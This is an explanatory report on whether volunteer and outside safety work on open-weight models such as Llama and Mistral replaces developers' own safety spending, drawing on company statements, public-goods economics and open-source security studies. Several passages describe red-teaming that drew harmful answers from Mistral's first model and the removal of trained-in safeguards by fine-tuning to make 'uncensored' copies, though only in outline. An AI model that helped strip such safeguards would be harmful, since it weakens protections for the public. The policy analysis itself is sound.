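# Does the Open-Source Community Replace Open-Weight Developers' Own Safety Work?

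## What open-weight developers say about outside safety work

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released open-weight large language models, which read and write text. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

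Companies that publish weights have argued since at least 2023 that publication makes models safer, because it lets many people outside the company test them, find faults and help correct them. Governments have less reason to require this work of developers if outsiders do it well, but there is a risk that developers will rely on outsiders who don't do it.

### Weights, code and safeguards

Developers often describe open-weight models as "open source", and they borrow the case for outside scrutiny from open-source software. Source code is text that programmers can read, so an outsider who suspects a fault can trace it to a line and propose a correction. If the project's maintainers accept the correction, every user who installs the next update gets it. A model's weights are numbers, about seven billion of them in Mistral's first model, set by an automatic training process. No single number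 holds the instruction to refuse a question about bomb-making. Outsiders can put thousands of questions to the model and record the activity inside it, but they cannot find a fault by reading the weights.

Developers may also withhold material that would help explain the numbers. According to the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Mistral does not disclose how it acquired its training data and keeps some of its training code proprietary. Someone who downloads a Mistral model therefore gets something closer to a finished program than to its source code. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a similar view from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, that open source works well for operating systems but that nobody can scrutinise AI models in the same way. This is a fair point about reading a model, but it applies less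 to testing one, since anyone who has the weights can try as many prompts as their computing budget allows without the developer's permission.

Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse or avoid harmful output. Developers train some into the weights, for instance by showing the model many examples of refusals. Others run outside the model, such as a filter on the company's server or a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA* describes Mistral's Shieldstral, a guard model for which other developers write the rules in ordinary language. Server filters are not included when a company releases a model's weights, so DeepSeek committed in December 2026 to testing models without those filters before any open release, as Liu reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*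 (2026).

Safeguards trained into a model are released with its weights, but users can change them. Fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on new data, can adapt it to legal or medical work, and can also strengthen, weaken or remove its safeguards. If someone deliberately removes them, the result is a safety-stripped model, which people often share or sell as "uncensored". The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considers this the main difference from open-source software. It argues that community review generally makes open software more secure, whereas open weights let users remove the guardrails "with minimal effort".

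A developer's safety investment is its own spending on safety work, which covers staff, computing power, testing before release, and response to problems afterwards. Meta (2023) listed typical items when it announced Llama 2. Its teams had red-teamed the model, meaning that they tried to make it behave harmfully, and had used the prompts they wrote for further fine-tuning. Meta had also paid third parties to do the same, and because it paid for that testing, the testing counts as part of its own investment. It documented known shortcomings, wrote a guide for responsible use and a policy on forbidden uses, and promised updated versions. Outside contributors are people and organisations that work on a released model without being employed or paid by its developer to do so. They include volunteers, academics, non-profits, government institutes and other firms.

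### The claim in its makers' words

Meta made an early version of the claim in that same announcement. It said that opening the model let developers and researchers stress-test it, "identifying and solving problems fast, as a community", and that Meta's own teams could learn from this and fix vulnerabilities. In this account, outsiders find problems and solve some of them, while Meta keeps staff to take in the findings and repair the next version.

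Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument at greater length in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open systems should be safer because they are more transparent and "can be widely scrutinized". The idea comes from what programmers call Linus's law, that with enough people looking at the code, every bug is obvious to someone. Zuckerberg also described Meta's own testing and red-teaming before release. He presented public testing as an addition to that work and did not suggest that Meta could do less. The essay was written to win over developers and legislators, so it is poor evidence of what Meta went on to spend on safety.

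Meta shipped its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg promised to resume some open releases "soon" and made two arguments about scrutiny.

One concerns security. Widely deployed open-source systems have proved more secure, he wrote, because more people can find vulnerabilities, harden the systems and "easily upgrade to the latest most secure versions". These advantages apply unequally to model weights. More people can look for flaws in a published model, but hardening it takes training data and computing power as well as a good idea. The upgrading advantage applies least, because downloaded weights do not update themselves, and users who prefer an older version or a copy with its safeguards removed can keep it.

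Zuckerberg cited the example of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which had relied on open models while handling a security incident. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools blocked the forensic work, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This is good evidence that an open model can help defend other software, but not that outsiders made the model itself safer.

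Zuckerberg's other argument concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He reasoned that nobody will give sensitive tasks to a personal AI agent they distrust, so agents must be aligned before billions of people will adopt them. Once billions are "using and scrutinizing" such agents, he concluded, alignment to individuals' interests will have been solved. This argument applies to personal agents whether or not anyone publishes their weights. It also assumes that the agents people trust are trustworthy, but people do trust products whose defects they cannot see. An agent that serves its owner faithfully may still harm others, though Zuckerberg allowed for "important legal and safety boundaries". And if alignment has to come before mass adoption, the developer must do most of the work before billions of users can confirm the result.

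Critics mostly focused on a different part of the essay. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asking what made Meta think that anyone could control a system far smarter than people. The 2026 essay remains close to the 2024 one on who does the testing. Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories should continue to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for each release.

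Mistral has come closer to saying that others should do the safety work. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI wrote that open models would let public institutions and private companies "audit generative systems for flaws", and that application developers could set the guardrails they wanted. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, alongside that statement. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports that Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then compiled 178 questions and answers showing that the model would explain how to kill one's wife and discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Röttger objected that Mistral had said nothing publicly about safety evaluation. At some point after he posted the results, Mistral added a note to its release page saying that the model had no moderation mechanism and that the company hoped to work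 with the community to make it "finely respect guardrails".

The episode is a small example of the audit that Mistral had predicted. Within days, an outsider examined the model without pay from its developer and found serious faults. 404 Media could trace one change to him, a disclosure, but the weights already in circulation stayed the same.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then defended the release as deliberate. "It was not a mistake," he told an audience in October 2023, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best route to safety was a model that could answer anything, with its users then telling it what to refuse. He said responsibility for safe distribution "lies with the application maker", though companies like Mistral should supply the tools for guardrails. He repeated the argument that December on a podcast,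 which Midha, Mensch and Ermon (2024) reissued as *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)*, comparing a language model to a programming language and saying there is "no point in regulating something that is neutral in itself".

Of these statements, this one comes closest to describing replacement, but Mensch was assigning a duty to outside contributors, not reporting that they had taken it up or that Mistral had cut back as a result. By 2026 outside auditing had become less prominent in his case for open models. In July he urged companies to adopt open models to keep control of their data and escape their suppliers' "immense leverage". The Next Web pointed out in *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* that this argument leads directly to Mistral's own products. In September he called the American debate over AI safety a cover for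 his rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down, as Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026).

The claim about scrutiny is now widely shared. Mensch and Meta's Yann LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which holds that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. More than 1,800 others also signed, many of them academics and campaigners who don't sell models. DeepSeek made a similar point in its December 2026 policy, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The fullest industry version is an open letter of 24 July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with Meta, Mistral and Microsoft among its 25 original signatories. The signatories wrote that open weights let a broad community examine models' behaviour, "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards,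 and improve them over time". Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google.

The signatories wanted to head off restrictions in Washington, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but they conceded that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse". They also asked policymakers to expand researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation frameworks, which suggests that they did not expect the broad community to do all this unaided.

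Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has its own interest in the question, replied three days later. It asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but not for a ban on open weights. It argued that testing before release should determine whether wide access favours defenders. It suggested that in biology, an attack might take far less time to prepare than a defence. In such a case, outside scrutiny that begins when the weights are published would come too late.

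### Four questions

Developers' statements establish what they promise. Whether the outside community stands in for a developer's own safety work depends on four further questions:

1. Do outside contributors do safety work on released models, and how much of it?
2. Does that work improve the models people actually run?
3. Do safety-stripped copies offset the improvement?
4. Does the developer spend less on safety because outsiders do this work?

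Economists have terms for the last of these. Suppose a school gives a child a free maths tutor for two hours a week, and the parents, who used to help with homework for three hours, now help for two. The tutor's work is a substitute for theirs, and the hour they dropped is crowding out, a fall in one party's contribution caused by another's. The child gets four hours of help, which is more than before but less than the five they would have had if the parents had not cut back. Suppose instead that the tutor sends home a note on exactly where the child is stuck, so that an hour with a parent achieves more than before, and the parents decide to help for four hours. The tutor's work is then a complement to theirs.

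In Meta's 2023 account, outside safety work complements its own, since outsiders' discoveries make its engineers more effective. Under Mensch's division of labour, application makers' work would be a substitute if Mistral did less because it expected them to do it. Expectation alone can lead a developer to cut back before outsiders have done any work, and the total amount of safety work then falls.

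Counts of public repositories, surveys of contributors, the research literature and records of organised testing can show whether outsiders do safety work. Repository counts need care, because thousands of modified models may include very few that anyone set out to make safer. Learning whether the work improves the models in use requires checking that somebody reported a flaw, somebody corrected it, and users run the corrected version. Röttger's audit covers the first of these steps. Experiments also help, especially those on transfer, which test whether an attack developed on one model works on another, because a flaw that outsiders find in an open model may lead to repairs in a closed one.

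Researchers can count safety-stripped models and their downloads, and measure how much it costs to remove the safeguards. These figures are hard to weigh against the benefits because the two have no common unit. A novelist who downloads an uncensored model to write a murder scene does negligible harm, while one poisoner might do a great deal.

Whether a developer spends less on safety because of outsiders is the hardest thing to establish. Economists can model the conditions under which a company would cut back. Open-source software offers a longer history for comparison, the law may require a minimum level of spending, and case reports can document what particular developers did with their staff and testing. None of this shows what a developer would have spent if outsiders had done nothing. If a company's safety team shrinks after an open release, the cause may be outside help, a bad quarter,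 or a race with a rival. A steady budget doesn't rule out an effect, because the budget might have grown without outside help.

Comparing open developers with closed ones does not solve the problem, because companies choose whether to release their weights. A firm that cares little about safety might both release its weights and test them lightly, without either decision causing the other. Comparing Meta's open Llama models with its later closed model, Muse Spark, keeps the company the same, but in the nearly three years between Llama 2 and Muse Spark, the models grew far more capable and Meta set up a new AI laboratory. A convincing test would need an event that changed how much safety work outsiders did on one developer's models without changing that developer's money, rivals or legal duties.

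## Economic models of when outside work replaces a developer's own

Economic theory can show when a self-interested developer would want to cut its safety spending because of outsiders' work, but it cannot measure how much any developer has actually cut. The incentive to cut depends mostly on whether outside work does the same job as the developer's own, and on whether the developer gains anything from doing the job itself.

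### Safety work as a public good

A public good is something people can use without paying and without leaving less for others, like the light from a lighthouse. Safety work on a published AI model is fairly close to a public good. When somebody finds and corrects a flaw, everyone who runs the corrected version benefits, and so does the developer, even if someone else did the work.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) became the standard account of how people voluntarily fund public goods. In its model, each contributor cares about the total, not who provides it, and decides how much to give while taking everyone else's gifts as fixed. The paper shows that, under weak assumptions, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of gifts that nobody wants to change given what the others are giving. A small transfer of wealth between contributors leaves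 the total unchanged because each adjusts their gift by the amount they gained or lost. A large transfer can change the total because it changes who contributes. Similarly, if a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the good, they treat the tax as a gift they have already made and reduce their own gifts by the same amount.

A small example shows what this means for safety. Suppose a developer supplies d units of safety effort at a cost of 1 each, and outside contributors supply v units. The developer chooses d to maximise

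10·ln(d + v) − d

where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit of safety worth less than the one before. The developer adds effort until the next unit is worth exactly what it costs. That happens when 10/(d + v) = 1, so d + v = 10. If outsiders do nothing, the developer supplies 10. If they supply 4, it supplies 6. Total safety is 10 in both cases, and the outsiders have in effect made a donation to the developer's shareholders. They could raise the total only by supplying more than 10 themselves, and by then the developer would have stopped work.

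Crowding out is complete in this model partly because the developer wants the same amount of safety however rich it is. In the fuller theory, free help is like extra income, and a contributor spends some of it on the public good, so the total amount of that good rises a little. This effect is probably negligible for a company of Meta's size, but a small laboratory that cannot afford all the testing it wants might put most of the saving back into safety.

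Outside effort may also be less productive than the developer's, because volunteers repeat one another's tests or lack the training data. If each outside unit counts for half, the developer wants d + v/2 = 10, and with v = 4 it supplies 8. Safety stays at 10 while total hours rise from 10 to 12, so someone who counted only hours might mistakenly conclude that the community had made the model safer.

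If the two kinds of work are complements, the result reverses. Suppose the developer's payoff is 6·√(d·v) − d, so that neither side's effort achieves anything without the other's. The developer's best choice is then d = 9v, which means supplying 9 units when outsiders supply 1 and 36 when they supply 4. This fits a situation in which outsiders find a model's failures and the developer's engineers fix them. The formula is extreme in that the developer does nothing when outsiders do nothing, whereas companies with closed models do test them.

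Milder help may leave the developer's spending unchanged. For example, a developer whose payoff from d units of safety work is 10·ln(d) minus its costs will do 10 units when each costs 1. If outsiders publish testing tools that cut the cost per unit to 0.80, it will do 12.5 units and still spend 10.

In this example, safety-stripped copies reduce the value of safeguards to the developer. If 30% of use moves to such copies, and the developer's gain from safeguards falls in proportion, the 10 in the first formula becomes 7. The developer then wants d + v = 7, so with v = 4 it supplies only 3. Users who keep the safeguards get 7 units of safety instead of 10, and if the stripped copies have none, the average across all use is 4.9. The 30% is illustrative, and the proportional fall in the developer's gain is an assumption. If newspapers blame the developer for what people do with stripped copies,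 it might instead spend more on making its safeguards hard to remove.

The outcome also depends on timing. The standard model assumes that everyone chooses at once, but a developer does much of its testing before release and most outsiders start afterwards. Suppose outsiders would raise total safety to 6 if it were lower and would otherwise do nothing. When everyone chooses at once, the developer supplies all 10 units. When the developer goes first and cannot add more later, it does better by supplying nothing, and total safety falls from 10 to 6. Its net benefit is then 10·ln 6, or about 17.9, compared with 10·ln 10 − 10, or about 13.0, if it supplied all 10 units itself.

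The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the developer cannot do more safety work after outsiders have done theirs. If it could, it would want to add the missing 4 once outsiders had brought safety to 6. The assumption is more realistic for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer cannot correct the copies people already have. But it can still put the extra work into its next release.

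### Sum, best effort or weakest effort

So far the developer's work and the outsiders' have mostly added up. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, pointed out that reliability can depend on several people's efforts in other ways. It may depend on the total, on the best single effort, or on the weakest. A flood wall that a whole village piles up is a case of total effort, while a wall in which each household builds its own stretch is only as good as its lowest stretch. The developer's payoff from the first example, with the total replaced by the best or the weakest effort, gives very different results:

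| Safety depends on | Developer's effort when outsiders supply 0 | Developer's effort when outsiders supply 4 | Safety when outsiders supply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Best effort | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Weakest effort | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The middle row is the most worrying. The developer could still supply 10 for a payoff of 13.0, but it gets 10·ln 4, or about 13.9, by relying on the outsiders' 4 and doing no work itself. Outside work that is good enough for the developer then replaces work that would have been much better. In the bottom row, the developer has no reason to exceed the weakest contributor, so it does more only if that contributor does.

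The results of red-teaming depend mostly on testers' total effort. A tester who tries prompts in Swahili, or who knows how people launder money, tests things that others have missed, and Paul Röttger's 178 questions to Mistral's first model added to whatever Mistral had tried itself. Duplicated tests add nothing, and finding a flaw helps users only if somebody also repairs it.

Safety research is closer to best effort. If one group publishes a training method that makes refusals harder to remove, every developer can adopt it, and nobody has much use for the second-best method. Developers should therefore be more tempted to rely on others for research than for red-teaming. This temptation has limits, because a company needs its own researchers to judge and apply a published method, and some problems can only be studied on models that the company has not released.

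Against a determined attacker, safeguards depend on the weakest effort, because the attacker can look through every available copy of a model and choose the least protected. The outsider who matters is then whoever removed the safeguards most thoroughly. If that puts v at zero, the developer in the economic model gives up on safeguards altogether, as shown in the table's bottom row.

Most people are not determined attackers, though, and use whatever copy is easiest to get. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accounts for this difference in comparing four ways to release a model. Sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from published weights, but in the baseline calculation the safeguards still deter 62% of misuse by opportunists, while making legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. On the paper's social welfare scale, open weights score −1.11 with safeguards and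 −1.96 with minimal restrictions. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them. The result still shows that safeguards can be worth building even when some users will remove them, so the bottom row of the table overstates a developer's reasons to give up.

### Openness helps attackers too

The analysis so far leaves out attackers, who search a model for flaws to exploit. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, considered them in the case of software. Advocates of open source argued that publishing code allows outside scrutiny, and companies selling closed software replied that it helps attackers. Anderson showed that, under reasonable assumptions, both effects are real and the same size. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) wrote that opening a system lets attackers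 find vulnerabilities faster but "helps the defenders exactly as much".

The reasoning uses the standard assumption that remaining flaws become harder to find in proportion to the testing already done. Suppose an attacker's chance of finding an unrepaired flaw on a given day is 30 divided by the number of days defenders have spent testing. After 300 days of testing on a closed system, the chance is 10%. Suppose also that opening the system makes both attackers and defenders search three times as fast. The defenders' 300 days are then equivalent to 900 days at the old speed, which cuts an attacker's chance to 3.3% for each day of searching at the old speed. But attackers now do three days' worth of that searching each day, so their daily chance is 10% again.

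Anderson hoped the result would help people focus on cases where something breaks the symmetry. For open weights, the most obvious break is in repairs. The calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find and that everyone gets the fix, but downloaded weights do not update themselves. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals is a different problem. Defenders can't make it harder by searching for flaws beforehand, because the attacker isn't exploiting a flaw they could have found and fixed.

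Equal help to both sides is neutral only if the defenders keep working as hard as before, so crowding out can also upset the balance. If the developer responds to openness by stopping its tests after 150 days, and nobody makes up the difference, those days are equivalent to 450, and the attacker's daily chance doubles to 20%.

Attackers and defenders may also have had different access before the release. Commey assumes that people who cannot use a given model will eventually get an adequate substitute, by theft, through an intermediary or from another company. Release therefore gives the most help to those who would have waited longest. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes quickly and attackers slowly, and after a year release has added about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders. Swapping the two speeds reverses the advantage. Release can still favour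 attackers who already had good substitutes if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Finally, defenders who get access to a model still have to deploy a defence. Commey considers giving selected defenders a model a year before everyone else. If they take two years on average to deploy a defence, and adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute for the model, the defenders finish first only 11% of the time. Extending their head start indefinitely would hardly improve the odds. An outside contributor who finds a fault in published weights faces the same difficulty.

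### Developers and the firms that adapt their models

Many outside contributors are companies that fine-tune a model to sell it for a particular use. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship between such a company, the adapter, and the developer of a general-purpose model. They first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then decides how good to make its model, and the adapter decides whether to improve it further. Some adapters contribute, some free-ride by selling the model as it comes, and some abstain. The 2023 version concerns performance, but the reasoning also applies to safety if customers pay for safety.

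If the developer and the adapter have the same costs, which rise with the square of effort, the developer's best effort is half its share of the revenue. With an equal split, each supplies 0.25 and the finished product reaches 0.50. The developer's best effort does not depend on the adapter's, so a more capable adapter would improve the product without causing the developer to cut back.

That contradicts the public-goods example because the two models differ in one assumption. In the fine-tuning game, revenue rises linearly, so the developer's next unit earns the same amount whatever the adapter does. In the public-goods example, each unit of safety is worth less than the last, so outsiders' work leaves only less valuable units for the developer to add. Diminishing returns seem more plausible for testing, because people tend to find the easy flaws first. But a hospital might pay nothing for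 a model that is nearly safe enough and a great deal for one that is, in which case an adapter's work would make the developer's more valuable.

The formula implies that a developer that charges adapters nothing would invest nothing in the base model, because its share of their revenue is zero. Since companies do invest heavily in models they give away, they must be getting their return elsewhere, perhaps from hosting, reputation, or weakening a rival's product.

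A second paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), treats safety as what both sides produce and adds a regulator who can require a minimum level. Without regulation, an equal revenue split again leads each side to contribute 0.25, for a total of 0.50 in the finished product. Suppose the regulator then requires only adapters to reach 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer now knows that an adapter who wants to sell anything must reach 0.49 from wherever it starts. If the revenue split stays equal, the developer's effort falls from 0.25 to zero under the paper's formulas. The adapter does all the work, safety falls to 0.49, and the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245.

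A weaker requirement can reduce safety more. Under the same formulas, the developer still supplies nothing when the minimum is 0.38, and the finished product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38. With a minimum of 0.60, the product gets safer, although the developer's effort drops to about 0.05. Safety can therefore improve even when a developer leaves nearly all the work to others, so evidence of crowding out does not by itself show harm.

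The size of the effect on the developer depends on how it and the adapter split the revenue. In the paper's worked example, the two sides renegotiate the split once they know about the 0.49 rule. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, its effort barely changes, at 0.245, and the adapter loses its entire profit. The paper also proves that, under any fixed split that leaves both sides with a share, some weak requirement on adapters lowers safety. Requirements on both sides avoid the problem. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles to 1.00 and both sides' profits rise to 0.25, because each can now rely on the other to do its part.

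Arthur Mensch's position that application makers should be responsible for safe distribution is close to a requirement on adapters alone. The developer in this game cuts back because the law guarantees that someone else will do the remaining work, so a promise from volunteers should have a weaker effect. A requirement on adapters is also hard to enforce, because anyone can download open weights, and an anonymous user who ignores the minimum gives the developer no such assurance. Developers' legal duties differ from place to place, and few are as simple as a single number.

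### Recent work on open release

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine why companies publish their models and what follows, but most don't consider whether a developer does less of its own work when outsiders help. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer chooses how open to be and gains reputation from openness. Openness also shifts the cost of running the model to users, but raises the developer's costs of documenting the release and managing its risks. The quality of the base model is fixed before the game starts, so the developer cannot respond to outside help by making a worse one.

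Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, studied a developer that sets both its openness and its licence fee, knowing that a rival will arrive later. Forcing the developer to be fully open can make the rival so attractive to customers that the developer stops trying to keep them and raises its fee before they leave. Adapters may then do less work on the model at first, even though openness has made that work easier. Adaptation in the paper makes a product more useful, not necessarily safer, but the amount of outside work still depends partly on the developer's own terms.

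Openness might also improve safety by slowing development, even without outside testing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In one scenario, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common speed limit extends it to 69 months and lowers the risk to 4%. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Safety researchers would then have longer to prepare for each advance.

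Gan holds each laboratory's spending on safety constant, so outside work cannot crowd it out in the model. Gan acknowledges that the ideal is also far from an ordinary release of weights, because real releases arrive late and laboratories keep some research private.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest to the developers' own claim. It describes a "scrutiny channel" through which open weights attract red-teaming, studies of models' inner workings and reproducible tests from researchers around the world, all of which add to the total stock of oversight. In the public-goods model, when outside work simply adds to a developer's own, the developer cuts its own work by one unit for every unit it receives. But the paper also says that no single company's safety team could match the scale or diversity of the outside work. If so, much of that work differs from what the company would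 have done, and it replaces less of the company's own. The argument for openness is therefore stronger when it emphasizes how outsiders' work differs from a developer's than when it emphasizes the number of outsiders.

None of these papers models a developer that chooses both whether to publish its weights and how much to spend on safety, given what outsiders do. Commey's account of the developer's motives comes closest. A private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of harm it bears, so it may publish too readily when the harm from misuse falls on others. The 10 in the first example likewise counts only what safety is worth to the developer. If safety were worth three times as much to the public, the right total would be 30, and the developer would be doing too little even before any outsider contributed.

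### Why crowding out may be partial

People do not seem to give in the way the standard model assumes. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) showed that assuming contributors care about their own gifts only for their effect on the total leads to untenable conclusions, and called for another look at what motivates them. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni had some volunteers pay a compulsory tax towards a shared good. In theory, their voluntary gifts should have fallen by the full amount of the tax, but they fell by less. Andreoni took this as support for the idea that people get some private benefit from the act of giving, which economists call a warm glow.

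A company can benefit privately from its own safety work by improving its reputation. Customers, regulators and prospective employees may value a published test report from the developer more than the same report from a stranger. Suppose this adds 8·ln(d) to the developer's payoff in the first example. The developer then supplies 18 units when outsiders supply none and 16 when they supply 4. Total safety rises from 18 to 20, so half of the outside work now adds to the total.

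Concern for its reputation gives a developer a reason to keep up the safety work that people can see. The developer may still cut work they cannot see, such as checking training data or rerunning old tests on a new version. Reputation can also make outside testing a complement to the developer's own. If journalists are likely to publish whatever outsiders find, the developer avoids some embarrassment by fixing flaws first, and its own tests become more valuable as the number of outside testers grows.

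*Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* modifies the 1986 theory so that contributors do not know one another's incomes. In this version, crowding out can be less than, equal to, or more than one-for-one. The last case matters here because developers seldom know how much outside testing their models will get. In the first example, a developer that expects 6 units of outside work but receives 2 will have supplied only 4 itself, leaving a total of 6.

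### Telling the cases apart

Comparing a developer's work on different risks would be more informative than measuring the size of its safety budget. If a new government institute starts testing models for help with biological weapons but not for fraud, a developer that treats outside work as a substitute should cut its biological testing relative to its fraud testing. The same company does both kinds of testing, with the same budget and rivals, so this comparison avoids some of the difficulties of comparing companies. One weakness is that the developer may simply move staff from biology to fraud. That would be a sensible use of outside help, and it would change what the staff do but not how many there are.

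If outside work complements the developer's own, the developer would likely hire more people to receive reports and make repairs as reports increase, and the time between a report and a corrected release would likely not grow. In research, a sign of replacement would be a company closing projects in the areas where outsiders publish most and adopting their methods instead. A developer that thinks safeguards are only as effective as those on the least protected copy of its model would likely react to the first version with its safeguards removed, either by spending less on trained-in refusals or by trying to make them harder to remove.

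The timing of a developer's cutbacks can show whether it is relying on outside work already done or on work it expects. In the fine-tuning game with regulation, the developer cuts back on safety work as soon as it knows that adapters must comply, before any adapter has done anything. In the simple public-goods example, it responds to effort it can already observe. The best evidence would be internal plans written after a rule or testing programme is announced but before the outside work starts, though companies rarely publish such plans.

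Measures of spending would also need to be compared with a measure of safety, such as how many attacks from a fixed list still succeed. In the example where volunteers are half as productive, total hours rise but safety stays the same, and in the example with cheaper tools, safety rises on the same budget.

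## What surveys and past failures show about volunteer security work in open-source software

Programmers have been checking one another's open-source code for more than thirty years, which is the longest record of the outside scrutiny that open-weight developers promise. It shows how much security work people do voluntarily, and who steps in after they miss something. It can't show what Meta or Mistral would spend on safety, because many open-source projects have no company behind them.

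### Linus's law and its tests

The programmer Eric Raymond stated Linus's law in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay about how volunteers built the Linux operating system: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will soon pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond named the law after Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, who told him that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

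Raymond's claim was about bugs of every kind, but security flaws are a harder test of it because ordinary use seldom reveals them. Users complain when a word processor loses a page, but they don't notice a flaw that appears only when an attacker sends a malformed message.

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They used version-control logs to count how many developers had changed each file and to see whether those developers also worked together elsewhere. Files changed by otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to have a known vulnerability. They took this as support for the law, since people who work apart probably catch fewer of one another's mistakes. But files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

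Extra developers may well cause some flaws. Meneely argued in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that each new developer makes it harder for a team to communicate and share knowledge. The 16-fold difference doesn't measure that effect, though, because large and important files attract both more developers and more people looking for flaws. The logs also leave out anyone who read a file without changing it.

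*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) came closer to counting readers. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, records who reviewed each change before it was accepted. The researchers compared 159,254 of these reviews with 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped to review fixes for other vulnerabilities. This benefit of experience is hard to attribute to how reviewers were assigned, because a project would presumably send its most experienced reviewers to its riskiest files. The number of people who have looked at something is therefore a poor guide to its security unless some of them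 know what to look for.

Schryen (2011), in *Is open source security a myth*, compared published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used open and closed software packages, using the US government's vulnerability database and newly collected data on patches. Open and closed packages did not differ significantly in the disclosure of vulnerabilities or in how vendors patched them. This fits Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, but it is weak evidence for it. The number of published vulnerabilities depends on both how many exist and how many people look for them, so software with fewer flaws could have the same count if more people searched it.

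Flaws in open code can last for years. Schryen cites a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code line by line. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, the security expert Schneier (2020) relayed figures from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, showing that vulnerabilities in open-source projects went undetected for more than four years on average and then usually took just over a month to fix. By those figures, finding a flaw took about forty times as long as fixing it, much as Torvalds had suggested. Schneier pointed out that being able to evaluate open code doesn't mean anyone has done so.

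### How much time contributors spend on security

The Linux Foundation (2020), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, worked with Harvard researchers to survey nearly 1,200 contributors. On average, respondents spent 2.27% of their contributing time on security, or less than 14 minutes for someone who contributes ten hours a week, and they had little wish to spend more. Their main motives for contributing were to add a feature or fix they needed, to learn, and to do something creative. One respondent, quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Developers Say Securing Their Code Is 'Insufferably Boring' and 'Soul-Withering'*, thought security was "best left for the lawyers and process freaks".

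The researchers emailed contributors to a list of popular projects, according to AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020). They also opened the survey to everyone else, as the Linux Foundation's *FOSS Contributor Survey 2020* explains. People on widely used projects would probably pay more attention to security than most, so the average time spent on security across all open-source software might be even lower. On the other hand, respondents estimated their own time, and someone who fixed a dangerous memory error may have counted it as ordinary bug fixing. The sample was also 91% male and mostly from North America and Europe, as Nasni Consultants noted.

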